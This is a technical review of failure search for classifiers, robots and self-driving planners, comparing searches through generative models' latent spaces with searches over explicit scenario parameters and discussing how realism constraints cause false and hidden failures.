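# Generative models as realism constraints in failure search, and the failures they hide

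## Failure search with generative models: the terms and the question

Failure search is the automated search for inputs or scenarios in which a system under test behaves badly. Engineers run it on image classifiers, robots and the planning software of autonomous cars, because the most important cases are rare in recorded data and people can't write enough of them by hand. Without it, a system may look more reliable than it is. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested three robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The controllers succeeded 96 to 98% of the time on the standard tasks, but 38 to 55% of the time in environments that a search had picked out as hard, with objects, lights and cameras moved.

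A scenario is everything the tester sets before an agent runs: the environment, its starting state and the behaviour of others in it. An unconstrained search over scenarios soon produces absurd ones. Many testers therefore limit the search to scenarios produced by a generative model trained on real or human-made examples, which resemble the training data. This leaves open whether the failures found could really happen, and which real failures the search cannot reach.

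### A planner and a crash

The STRIVE method, introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), for example, tests a planner, the part of a self-driving system that uses the recent movements of nearby vehicles to decide where its own car goes next. STRIVE starts from a recorded traffic scene, leaves the past unchanged, and alters how the other vehicles drive over the next few seconds until one collides with the planner's car. It makes these changes through a learned model of traffic, which keeps the driving roughly realistic. A second search then looks for a path that would have avoided the collision. If there is none, the scenario is useless for judging the planner, because even a perfect driver would have crashed.

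Placing objects at random can miss the layouts in which a robot fails. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of a robot arm that puts a pot back on the stove after the user has emptied out the boiling water. In one home the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to empty the pot. The robot lifts it, reaches its torque limit as the arm extends, and drops it. A tester who samples object positions uniformly will hardly ever see such a spread-out kitchen, because the average distance between objects is about the same in almost every sample. Some of the sampled layouts also put the pot where the robot cannot reach it.

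Zhao and colleagues measured this by drawing environments uniformly, running the robot four times in each, and counting an environment as useful if the robot both failed and succeeded at least once. Out of 800 environments per controller, an average of 0, 29 and 179 were useful for the three controllers. In most of the others, the robot failed every time. The count somewhat understates the value of random sampling, because it excludes any environment where the robot failed all four times, whether that environment is impossible or the worst real failure in the set.

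With images the problem is more extreme. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that meaningful pictures make up a tiny portion of all possible combinations of pixel values. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) showed the effect on search in *SINVAD*. They looked for an image that would cause a set amount of "surprise" in a digit classifier, meaning internal activity unlike that seen in training. One search changed pixels and the other changed the input of a generative model. Both hit the target equally well, but the first image looked like static and the second looked like a digit. The comparison rests on example pictures judged by eye, though a different outcome is hard to imagine.

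A tester can also keep the pixel changes very small so the picture stays recognisable. But Riccio and Tonella note that such corruptions rarely occur in the field unless the camera is broken, and that a search limited to small edits stays close to its starting images.

### From a latent vector to a scenario

A generator is a trained generative model that turns a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, into an input or a scenario. The latent space is the set of all such vectors, and it has a known probability distribution, usually a standard normal, whose density is highest at zero and falls with distance. When a tester draws vectors from this distribution and passes them through the generator, the results follow the generator's learned distribution over scenarios. Testers use this learned distribution, called the prior, as a stand-in for what occurs in the world. The generator's range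 is the set of scenarios it can produce with non-negligible probability.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an example x and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over latent vectors, q(z|x). The decoder takes a vector z drawn from that distribution and reconstructs the example. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(z|x) and p(z), the distribution chosen for the latent space. The divergence term penalises differences between the two distributions, so a tester can later draw a vector from p(z) and decode it into a plausible example. The decoder serves as the generator, and the encoder can turn a real example into a starting point for the search. STRIVE's traffic model is a VAE with one latent vector per vehicle, and a further network computes p(z) from the map and the vehicles'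 recent motion. Its decoder outputs accelerations, which go through a simple physical model of a car, so even an improbable vector gives a motion that a car could perform.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs the generator with a discriminator, a classifier that labels examples as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to tell the two apart, and the generator's weights to produce outputs that the discriminator misclassifies. The discriminator isn't needed after training. The GAN in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (Volz, Schrum and colleagues, 2018) turns 32 numbers into a piece of a *Super Mario Bros.* level, 28 tiles wide and 14 high, with ten possible tile types. A standard GAN has no encoder, so a search that starts from a real example needs an extra network. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained one,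 which they call an inverter, to look for natural-seeming inputs that classifiers get wrong. GANs often make more realistic images than VAEs, but they are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator learns only a limited subset of the features in its data (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*). A search through that generator cannot recover the features it did not learn.

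Training a diffusion model involves adding a little random noise to examples at each step until almost nothing else remains, while a network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a new example, the tester starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. That starting noise serves as the latent vector. In the experiments of Maryam and colleagues, the search alters it while a text prompt specifies the kind of picture wanted. Some driving tests skip the latent search and train the model to produce failures directly. The model in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates collisions from noise, and it found them in a scenario where the cross-entropy method, which assumes that failures follow a Gaussian distribution, found none. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*,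 use flow matching, a related technique that learns to transform one distribution into another, in their case ordinary traffic into dangerous traffic.

### The search loop

Maryam and colleagues run the same loop on all three kinds of generator. It begins with a seed vector whose image the classifier gets right, and makes a population of altered copies:

z′ = z + δ·ε, with each entry of ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

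Here δ is the step size. The generator turns every copy into an image, and the classifier labels it. The loop then scores the image by taking the classifier's confidence in the correct class and subtracting its highest confidence in any other class. A score below zero means the classifier made a mistake. The loop keeps the lowest-scoring vectors, splices pairs of them together, adds new noise and repeats. When the best score stops changing, the loop doubles δ. It also clamps every number in a vector to the range observed during the generator's training, since vectors outside that range tend to give unrealistic images. The loop stops at the first mistake or when the budget runs out.

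Testing an agent takes a whole run instead of a single prediction, which requires far more computation because the agent's early actions change what it meets later. In each round, STRIVE decodes the latent vectors into trajectories, runs the planner in the resulting scene, and scores the distance between the planner's car and the other vehicles, with most of the weight on the vehicle and moment that come closest. The score also penalises vectors that are improbable under the prior. STRIVE improves the vectors using gradients instead of random mutations. It cannot compute gradients through the planner, so the traffic model includes an imitation of the planner's car, which STRIVE keeps adjusting to match the planner's actual driving.

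A loop that looks only for the worst score tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Quality-diversity search instead fills a grid of scenario types with the worst failure found for each type. The tester chooses the grid's axes. For the kitchen robot, Nikolaidis uses how rationally the user behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. A new scenario enters its cell if the cell is empty or if its failure is worse than the one already there. The search uses the scenarios in the grid as starting points for new ones.

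These methods began outside the safety testing of agents. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) searched a GAN trained on fingerprints for synthetic prints that each match many people, and named the method "latent variable evolution". Volz and colleagues applied the idea to game levels in 2018. They scored levels by letting an agent play them, much as a failure search would, but they wanted levels the agent could finish. SINVAD applied latent search to the testing of image classifiers in 2020. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020, published at a conference in 2021) combined latent search with quality-diversity search, which they called latent space illumination. On a grid with the number of enemies and the number of high-up tiles as axes, their best algorithm filled 21.5% of the cells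 after trying 10,000 levels, compared with 11.1% for vectors drawn at random from the latent distribution.

### Valid, realistic, probable, label-preserving

People who write about generated tests often call them "plausible" or "natural", and the words cover at least four properties that can come apart.

An input is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the system's task. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, though the classifier will still name an animal. A valid scenario must also be physically possible and solvable. If the task is to cook soup, a kitchen without a pot is invalid.

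A realistic input is one that could plausibly occur in deployment. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may still be recognisable as an animal, and so valid, but look like nothing a camera would record. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, show the same thing with scenarios from *Overcooked*, a game in which a human and a robot share a kitchen. They filled kitchens with random tiles and had a program repair them until the task was solvable. The resulting kitchens were all playable, but they were cluttered and quite unlike the ones people design.

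A scenario can be realistic and still be improbable under the prior, because that probability depends on the generator. Car crashes are realistic, but the data used to train STRIVE's traffic model contained no collisions, so the model assigns low probability to the driving that leads to one.

A change is label-preserving if the new input has the same correct answer as the original. Kang and colleagues generated one image that could be a 4 or a 9. If a search starts from a 4 and ends with an image that people read as a 9, it records an error when the classifier correctly answers "9". The same problem arises for agents when a change to the scene makes their instructions wrong. For example, if a robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search moves the bowl across the table, the instruction no longer fits the scene. The method in Zhao and colleagues' robot study moves such objects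 back only as far as needed for the instruction to fit again.

### False failures and hidden failures

The two most important distinctions for judging the method are whether a scenario lies inside the generator's range and whether it is possible in the world. To count as possible, a scenario must also be one in which some agent could have succeeded. Unavoidable crashes happen on real roads, but they count as impossible here because they reveal no fault in the planner.

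| | Possible in the world | Impossible in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the generator's range** | Real failures that the search can find | False failures |
| **Outside the generator's range** | Hidden failures | Nonsense that the generator keeps out |

False failures are common when nobody checks for them. Fontaine and colleagues found that most of the *Overcooked* kitchens from their GAN were unsolvable, even though they looked like human designs. The GAN assigns a tile to each location without ensuring that the kitchen has a pot or that the stove is reachable. The Mario GAN made broken pipes, and searching its levels turned up some that the agent could not finish. A search for failures makes this worse because every agent fails at an impossible task, so impossible scenarios get excellent scores.

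Evidence of hidden failures is harder to find, but STRIVE provides a little. With a strong penalty for improbable driving, Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the planner's car, so they relaxed the penalty for the vehicles closest to a collision. They noticed the problem because they already knew that collisions happen. A tester has no such knowledge about a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem for images, since their VAE learned from a small sample of plausible images and may represent the whole set badly.

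Reducing false failures tends to increase hidden failures, and vice versa. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, describe a common setting in GANs that pulls latent vectors towards their average, which makes the images more realistic but less varied. In driving, *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) reports a similar recurring tension, where searching only for failures can produce unrealistic behaviour and strict realism can weaken the search. False failures are easier to notice than hidden ones, because a tester can expose them by looking at the scenario or by showing that no agent could have succeeded in it. A hidden failure never appears in the results, so a search that finds no failures may mean that the agent is sound, or only that the generator could not produce the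 scenario in which it fails.

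## Choosing what to search: a latent space or explicit scenario parameters

The tester first has to decide which numbers a failure search will change. They can be the entries of a latent vector, which have no meaning until a generator turns them into a scenario, or explicit parameters whose meanings the tester has defined, such as the position of a bottle or the speed of a car. This choice determines which scenarios the search can reach. Later settings, such as a penalty for improbable latent vectors, only change which of those scenarios the search tries most often.

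### Searching a latent space: kitchens from a GAN

The *Overcooked* study by Fontaine and colleagues shows why a tester might want a generator. A human and a robot have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. For each one, they carry three onions to a pot one at a time, wait for the soup to cook, and take it on a dish to a serving counter. The kitchen is a grid of 15 by 10 tiles, and each tile holds one of eight things. That gives about 10¹³⁵ possible layouts, almost none of which look like a kitchen.

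The researchers built their training set from 77 levels of the commercial games, mirrored the layouts to get 308 examples, and trained a GAN with a 32-dimensional latent space. They searched that space with CMA-ME, a quality-diversity algorithm that draws latent vectors from a normal distribution. After each batch, CMA-ME shifts the distribution towards the vectors that filled empty cells of the grid or improved on scenarios already in it. They tested 10,000 kitchens in each run.

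Besides kitchens with missing pots and unreachable stoves, the GAN generated kitchens with no robot, which Fontaine and colleagues show on their project page. The page also lists faults such as a second human or a gap in the outer counter that would let the players walk out.

The researchers therefore repaired every kitchen before simulating it. They used an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here there is a variable for each pairing of an object with a tile, equal to 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. The constraints require

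- exactly one human and one robot
- one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points, with no more than six in total
- counters or appliances all the way round the edge
- a clear path from the human to the robot, every appliance and every empty floor tile.

The program expresses the last constraint as imaginary flow out of the human's tile. Flow can enter a tile with a counter or appliance but can't leave it, so it only reaches a tile if a path exists. Among the layouts that satisfy every constraint, the solver picks the one closest to the GAN's version. Each tile an object moves adds 1 to the distance and each deletion adds 20, so the solver usually moves a misplaced pot instead of deleting it.

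Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for repairing broken kitchens rather than simply giving them a bad score and letting the search avoid them. The tester usually needs the score to measure something else, in this case the team's performance, and the search would waste many of its trials on broken kitchens. But repair can also hide failures. The researchers capped the number of appliances to keep the robot's planning fast, so the search can never find a failure that depends on a kitchen having three pots.

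To find coordination failures, the search compared two robots in each kitchen. One was given the human's current subtask, and the other had to estimate it from the human's movements. The search looked for kitchens where their performance differed most, so a kitchen didn't score well just because everything was far apart.

In one kitchen, the simulated human picked up an onion at the same moment as the robot put the third onion in the pot. No empty pot was left, but the human went to the pot anyway and stood in the robot's way. In another kitchen, the two met in a narrow corridor and got stuck. The simulator frees stuck players by making them move at random, and the human happened to step back towards the onions. The robot's software treated the step as evidence that the human wanted an onion, so the robot stayed where it was and blocked the way to the dishes.

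Fontaine and colleagues point out that the failure at the pot comes from the program that imitates the human, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would do with a person. They also had 27 people play with the robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. The kitchens that had produced smooth teamwork in simulation did so with people as well. But people did not stay stuck for longer in the kitchens chosen for poor teamwork, because they quickly gave way to the robot. A realistic kitchen can still produce an unrealistic failure if the simulated human is crude.

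The researchers also tried searching the tiles directly, replacing 20 random tiles at a time and repairing the result. The kitchens this produced were solvable but had empty rooms and little of the symmetry of human designs, so the GAN did improve the style. The researchers did not compare the coordination failures that the two searches found, so it is unclear whether restricting the search to human-looking kitchens hid any failures.

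### Searching explicit parameters: bottles on a table

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched scenario parameters directly, without a generator. They tested a robot arm with shared autonomy, in which a user steers the arm with a joystick while software estimates which object the user wants and helps the arm towards it. Nine numbers describe a scenario with two bottles on the table. Four give the positions of the bottles, within an area of 25 by 20 cm that the arm can always reach. The other five set how far the simulated user's path deviates sideways from a straight line at five points, up to 5 cm at each. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds.

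Even with only nine numbers to search, the search method made a large difference. The researchers grouped scenarios into a grid by the distance between the bottles and how rational the user's inputs looked. Using 10,000 scenarios, quality-diversity search filled 62.8% of the cells. Uniform random sampling filled 22.3%, and CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that looks only for the worst score, filled 24.8%.

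Some failures were predictable, such as the arm going to the wrong bottle when the user steered badly and the bottles were close together. But the search also found failures with a user who steered almost perfectly. They happened when one bottle stood behind the other and the user wanted the one at the back. The arm reached the front bottle on its way and stopped there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two features of the setup. The software's cost function dropped sharply close to a bottle, so when the arm came near the front one, the software assigned nearly all the probability to that bottle. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently as the arm approached the next point on the path, and the robot's motion cancelled the push. When the researchers removed the drop in cost, the arm reached the right bottle. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real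 joystick. They add that a person could always free the arm by pushing as hard as possible, though this would mean fighting the robot.

Explicit parameters made this diagnosis easier. Neither axis of the grid measured whether the bottles were in line, but the researchers noticed the pattern when they replayed the failures and suggested adding alignment as a new axis. An engineer can also move only the front bottle 2 cm to the left and rerun the test, whereas a single change in a latent space usually alters several things at once.

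The setting was also easy for this approach, since two bottles can stand almost anywhere on a table. The user's inputs are harder to justify, because a straight line with five sideways deviations is only one way to imitate a person. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left the realism of both the inputs and the environments to future work.

### What a latent space leaves out: a controlled test

*Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search* (Hagg, Berns and colleagues, 2021) measured how much variety a search loses when it moves into a latent space, which neither of these studies did. It used simple two-dimensional shapes, each defined by 16 numbers that give the positions of eight control points around a centre. A smooth curve joins the points, and the shape is drawn as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The VAE learns from these pictures and never receives the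 16 numbers.

Their first experiment tested how well a VAE reproduces shapes that are missing from its training data. They took five base shapes and drew each one in 16 sizes and 16 rotations, which gave 256 pictures per shape. For each shape, one VAE trained on all 256 pictures, and three others trained with a different part held out:

| Task | Held out of training |
|---|---|
| Recombination | Middle sizes at middle rotations, though each size and each rotation still appears in other pictures |
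| Interpolation | The middle of one range, such as all medium sizes, at every value of the other |
| Extrapolation | One end of a range, such as all the largest sizes, at every value of the other |

They repeated this with 4, 8 and 16 latent dimensions and counted the pixels that differed between each original and its reconstruction. The error was lowest for shapes in the training data, higher for recombination and interpolation, and highest for extrapolation. Testers most need accuracy in extrapolation, because the scenarios most likely to make an agent fail are often more extreme than any on record.

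The encoder worked better than the decoder on the held-out shapes. Their latent vectors were about as far from the training shapes' vectors as those were from each other, so the encoder still separated unfamiliar shapes even when the decoder could not reconstruct them properly.

In their second experiment, Hagg and colleagues ran the same search in both spaces. They drew 512 random shapes and trained a VAE on them. A quality-diversity algorithm then kept a set of 512 shapes and tried to make them varied and symmetric. When two shapes in the set were too alike, it dropped the less symmetric one. It generated 32 new shapes in each of 1,024 rounds. In one version it changed the 16 parameters, and in the other it changed a latent vector of 8, 16 or 32 numbers and decoded the result. Both versions used the VAE to measure how alike shapes were. The researchers ran every configuration ten times.

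They compared the final sets by a measure called pure diversity, which they calculated on the pictures themselves so that neither search space had an advantage:

d(s, X) = the smallest L0.1 distance between shape s and any shape in the set X

PD(X) = the maximum, over every shape s in X, of PD(X − s) + d(s, X − s)

Here X − s is the set without the shape s. To calculate the diversity, one removes the shapes one at a time, recording each shape's distance to the nearest shape left, until none remain. The diversity is the largest sum of these distances that any order of removal gives. A near-copy of another shape adds almost nothing. L0.1 is a distance intended for data with many dimensions. For black-and-white pictures, its usual form grows with the tenth power of the number of differing pixels, so a few very odd shapes can make up most of the total. The measure is better for ranking two sets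 than for estimating how much more varied one is.

The parameter search produced significantly more diversity, and the latent search produced more symmetric shapes. Diversity and symmetry conflict to some extent, since symmetric shapes can vary in fewer ways.

The difference in diversity remained significant even with 32 latent dimensions, twice as many as the 16 parameters. Adding latent dimensions gives the decoder more inputs, but the shapes it produces still depend on what it learned from the same 512 pictures. Hagg and colleagues argue that the training data limit what a VAE can express, and that a latent search can get past this limit only through the model's errors.

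They also trained a new VAE on the 512 shapes that the parameter search had found and ran both searches again. The difference shrank but was still significant. The new VAE had better training examples, but they were still a limited sample, and the parameter search could keep moving beyond them. The VAE badly reconstructed many of the shapes that the parameter search found.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate it, because Hagg and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set or the type of generator. Both searches also seem to have used a mutation size of 0.1, which may not suit a latent space and a space of shape parameters equally well. A better-tuned latent search might have done somewhat better.

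### How far the result carries over to agents

The experiment used small VAEs, toy shapes and no agent. Hagg and colleagues assume that the result generalises, but they say that more work is needed to confirm it. Every setting of their 16 parameters also gives a proper shape, so all the extra diversity from searching the parameters directly is valid. In driving or cooking, much of that diversity would consist of scenarios that could never happen. The experiment therefore measures what a latent search misses, but not the false failures it avoids.

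Rempe and colleagues provide some evidence about false failures in driving. They compared STRIVE's latent search with one that directly changed the accelerations of a single car chosen in advance. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's attacking car behaved more normally, and more of STRIVE's collisions were avoidable.

| | Latent search (STRIVE) | Direct search over accelerations |
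|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration of the attacking car | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| Attacking car left the drivable area | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Scenarios with a way to avoid the crash | 83.5% | 73.4% |

The planner in this comparison replayed a recorded drive and could not react to other cars. The direct search could also adjust only one vehicle, while STRIVE could adjust all of them, so the search space was not the only difference. The figures cover only scenes where both methods succeeded, so we can't tell from them whether either method found crashes that the other could not reach.

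The best evidence for latent search comes from Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. They tested an obstacle-avoiding drone and a lane-keeping system for cars. Both have good explicit parameters, but Humeniuk and Khomh trained a VAE on test scenarios and searched its latent space. They found 3 to 4.6 times more failures than the baseline methods, which included searches in the original space. They also report high diversity among the tests.

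I think this result is compatible with what Hagg and colleagues found, although the two seem opposed at first.

In Hagg and colleagues' experiment, the latent search also did better on symmetry, the quality it was looking for. In a failure search, that quality is how badly the agent fails, so a latent search can find more failures with the same number of simulations and still reach fewer kinds of scenario. Humeniuk and Khomh wanted the VAE to learn from varied tests that already revealed failures, which concentrates the search on difficult scenarios. This makes the search efficient but doesn't make the scenarios realistic, and kinds of failure missing from those tests may become harder to find.

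"Parameters" also means different things in different studies. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), searching the latent space of a pretrained behaviour model consistently outperformed searching parameter space on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. The goal was to find behaviours, not test scenarios, and the parameters were a controller's own, which nobody chose for their meaning. Hagg and colleagues' 16 numbers each move a point on a shape, so their result is a poor guide to searches over parameters that no one can interpret.

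Good explicit parameters can also avoid much of the waste that leads people to use generators. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. Because most combinations of motor commands would not line the needle up with the port, the team described each starting position by two angles and an insertion depth, so that the needle always passes through the port. They then removed the positions that the robot could not reach. Random and genetic searches over these three numbers found a broader range of failure patterns than the same searches over ordinary spatial coordinates or over a space learned by principal component analysis. Principal component analysis is much simpler than a VAE, so the study doesn't show how a modern generator would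 have performed.

Nobody seems to have directly repeated Hagg and colleagues' test with a diffusion or flow model. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) gives part of the reason. Most evolutionary searches through such models look for a single best score rather than variety, and most change the latent vector with plain random noise, regardless of the model's structure. If such a search found little variety, the cause might be the search rather than the generator. Larger models trained on far more data should leave out less than a VAE trained on 512 shapes, but how much less is still unknown.

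### The advice, and the reply to it

Hagg and colleagues recommend searching explicit parameters whenever they are available and using the latent space to measure how similar two results are, because they found that the encoder could distinguish shapes that the decoder could not generate. A tester could do the same with kitchens by changing the tiles directly and using an encoder, such as one from a VAE trained on the same layouts, to decide whether two layouts are really different.

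But many domains have no usable parameters. *SINVAD*'s approach to image classifiers started from this problem. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* explains that pictures of real objects and scenes are expensive to collect and hard to sample at random. A photograph's pixels are parameters, but searching them mostly produces noise. Hagg and colleagues partly agree. They write that for images and video, a latent space learned from a large dataset already offers a vast number of outcomes, which may be enough for some uses.

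A domain can also have good parameters but constraints that are difficult to search within. In *Evolving Through the Looking Glass*, Bentley, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE on the valid part of a search space, so that an optimiser searching the latent space keeps to solutions that satisfy the constraints. This is useful when valid examples are easy to collect but a search rarely finds them. As with any other generator, the search may miss valid solutions that are unlike the training examples.

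### Criteria for choosing

Explicit parameters are the better choice when a short list covers the scenarios that matter and someone can write down what makes a scenario valid. The positions of bottles on a table or of a needle meet both conditions. If some combinations are invalid, the tester can filter or repair them without training a generator. Nikolaidis describes such a search for a task where a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. The search varied the package positions and the simulated person's behaviour, and an integer program repaired the arrangements. In one failure, the robot correctly estimated which package the person wanted, but the layout drove its arm towards its joint limits and it had to replan.

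Latent search makes more sense when people can recognise a realistic scenario but can't write rules for it. Camera images are the clearest case, and interactions among several drivers are similar. The tester then needs enough data to cover the situations of interest. A generator trained on 77 kitchens may imitate their style well, but it is weak evidence about what people's kitchens are like in general.

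A search can also combine a latent space with explicit parameters in one scenario. A generator might supply the background traffic while explicit parameters set the weather and the starting speed of the agent's car. Gaps in the training data then don't restrict the factors that the tester already knows how to describe.

Simulation time can change the decision. Humeniuk and Khomh note that one run can take from tens of seconds to several minutes. A team that has time for only a few hundred runs and wants to find failures it can fix may do best with a latent space learned from earlier difficult tests, even if it has good scenario parameters.

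To argue that a kind of failure does not occur, a team needs to say exactly what it searched. An outsider can understand and challenge a range like "two bottles anywhere in a 25 by 20 cm area", but "any kitchen that this GAN can produce" is much harder to check because no one has a list of the kitchens the GAN leaves out.

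## Setting how closely the search must follow the training data

Testers use numerical settings to control how far a search through a generator's latent space can move from ordinary scenarios toward strange ones. None of these settings has a standard value. Rempe and colleagues balanced the terms of STRIVE's score by inspecting a small set of generated scenarios, and Maryam and colleagues chose some of their settings after preliminary experiments.

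### Clamping and step size

Clamping keeps every latent number between a and b, the smallest and largest values seen in the generator's training:

z′ᵢ = min(max(zᵢ, a), b)

Clamping each number removes single extreme values but barely limits the vector as a whole. Among 1,000 random vectors of 100 numbers each, the largest number is usually a little over 4. A search clamped between −4 and 4 could still set all 100 numbers to 4, which random sampling would almost never do.

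The step size δ sets how far each mutation moves the vector. Maryam and colleagues measured the range of latent values for each generator and divided it by 10,000 to get a small step and by 1,000 to get a large one. The search through a GAN trained on handwritten digits found a mistake for 8 of 99 starting images with the small step and for 96 with the large one.

Larger steps sometimes produced worse tests. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the share of failures that people judged valid fell from 53% with the small step to 31% with the large one. For the diffusion model on the same data, the share stayed at about 60%. On photographs of house numbers, the diffusion model produced 66 failures with the small step and 95 with the large one, but the number that were both valid and label-preserving fell from 15 to 4. Both step sizes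 were only starting values, since the loop doubles δ when it gets stuck.

### Why the most probable vector is not a typical one

Another control is a penalty on latent vectors with low probability density. For a standard normal distribution, the density depends only on the vector's length ‖z‖:

log p(z) = −½‖z‖² + constant

Random sampling almost never produces a vector near zero, even though the density is highest there, so vectors near zero may not give the most ordinary scenarios. The squared length of a vector of d numbers is the sum of their squares, each of which averages 1, so it averages d. The GAN that Maryam and colleagues used for large photographs takes 128 numbers, which gives a typical length of √128, or about 11.3.

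The density at zero is about 6 × 10²⁷ times the density at a length of 11.3. But there is vastly more space at that distance from zero, and this outweighs the difference in density. The length r follows a chi distribution:

p(r) ∝ rᵈ⁻¹ · e^(−r²/2)

The first factor grows with the amount of space at distance r, and the second is the density, which falls as r increases. In 128 dimensions, 99% of vectors have lengths between about 9.5 and 13.2, and fewer than one in a million are shorter than 8. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) bases its test generator on this concentration of probability in an annulus, or ring.

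The effect is easy to miss in a two-dimensional drawing. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) gives an example in which the central 99% of two-number vectors have lengths from 0.1 to 3.2, which covers nearly the whole disc. By contrast, the starting noise in the large diffusion model that Maryam and colleagues tested has 16,384 numbers and a typical length of 128.

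A penalty on low density adds −α·log p(z) to the score that the search minimises, which amounts to adding (α/2)‖z‖². This pulls every vector towards zero, including those that already have a typical length. A strong enough penalty moves the search near zero, where the generator received almost no inputs during training. The results there may look bland and average, or be defective, because training did little to determine them.

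A tester can instead penalise unusual lengths by using the negative logarithm of the chi density:

penalty = ½‖z‖² − (d − 1)·log‖z‖

This penalty is lowest at a vector length of √(d − 1), so it discourages vectors that are too short or too long. It needs to be combined with clamping, because a vector with 11.3 in one position and zeros everywhere else has a typical length but is nothing like a random sample.

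Random mutation has the opposite effect to a density penalty, so without a correction, a long search drifts outwards. Each mutation raises a vector's expected squared length by δ²d, so four successive mutations with δ = 0.5 double the squared length of a typical vector.

### Truncation in image tests

Truncation moves a vector towards the average. The generators in the StyleGAN family first convert the random vector into an intermediate vector w, and truncation then applies

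w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average intermediate vector and ψ lies between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.6 each vector keeps 60% of its distance from the average.

Merabishvili and colleagues measured how this affects generated tests. They used StyleGAN2 generators for three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10. For each starting image, they found the alternative classes that the classifier scored highest. They then blended the image's intermediate vector with one from one of those classes, using binary search to find the smallest amount of blending that changed the classifier's prediction. An automatic check discarded results that differed too much from the starting image.

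For each setting, they collected 25 pairs of images from before and after the change. Two annotators who did not know the setting judged whether each changed image was a valid example of the original class. A "yes" therefore covers both validity and label preservation. The researchers measured diversity with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. They averaged it over pairs of the validated images. Each cell below gives the share of images the annotators accepted, followed by the diversity.

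| Truncation | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 1) | 44%, 0.194 | 92%, 0.240 | 52%, 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 48%, 0.224 | 96%, 0.236 | 52%, 0.404 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64%, 0.215 | 100%, 0.173 | 64%, 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 56%, 0.190 | 100%, 0.203 | 60%, 0.406 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80%, 0.152 | 96%, 0.166 | 68%, 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68%, 0.143 | 100%, 0.170 | 64%, 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 60%, 0.252 | 88%, 0.214 | 52%, 0.421 |

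Compared with no truncation, ψ = 0.6 produces far more valid digit images but less diversity, as expected. The trade-off is weaker on CIFAR-10. On Fashion MNIST, 92% of the images were already valid without truncation, so truncation reduced diversity with almost no gain in validity.

Several results don't fit a simple trade-off between validity and diversity. For digits, mild truncation (ψ = 0.9 or 0.8) raised both, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 lowered both. These differences may be noise, because each image counts for four percentage points. Even the largest change, from 11 valid digits to 20, is uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap (about 24 to 65% and 59 to 93%). The diversity figures for those two settings come from only 11 and 20 images.

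The adaptive setting starts without truncation and lowers ψ for each starting image only until the image passes a check of the classifier's confidence. For digits, it gave 15 valid failures from 161 starting vectors, compared with 20 from 455 at ψ = 0.6 and 11 from 504 without truncation. It also had the highest diversity. On CIFAR-10 it had almost no effect, giving 13 valid failures from 255 starting vectors, compared with the same number from 275 without truncation. A tester would have to try it on their own generator to know whether it helps.

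Moving towards the average can reveal failures as well as hide them. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without blending, lowering ψ until the classifier's answer changed. For Fashion MNIST, this gave 25 valid failures from only 93 starting vectors. One digit image that people rejected at ψ = 1 became recognisable at ψ = 0.55, where the classifier began to get it wrong.

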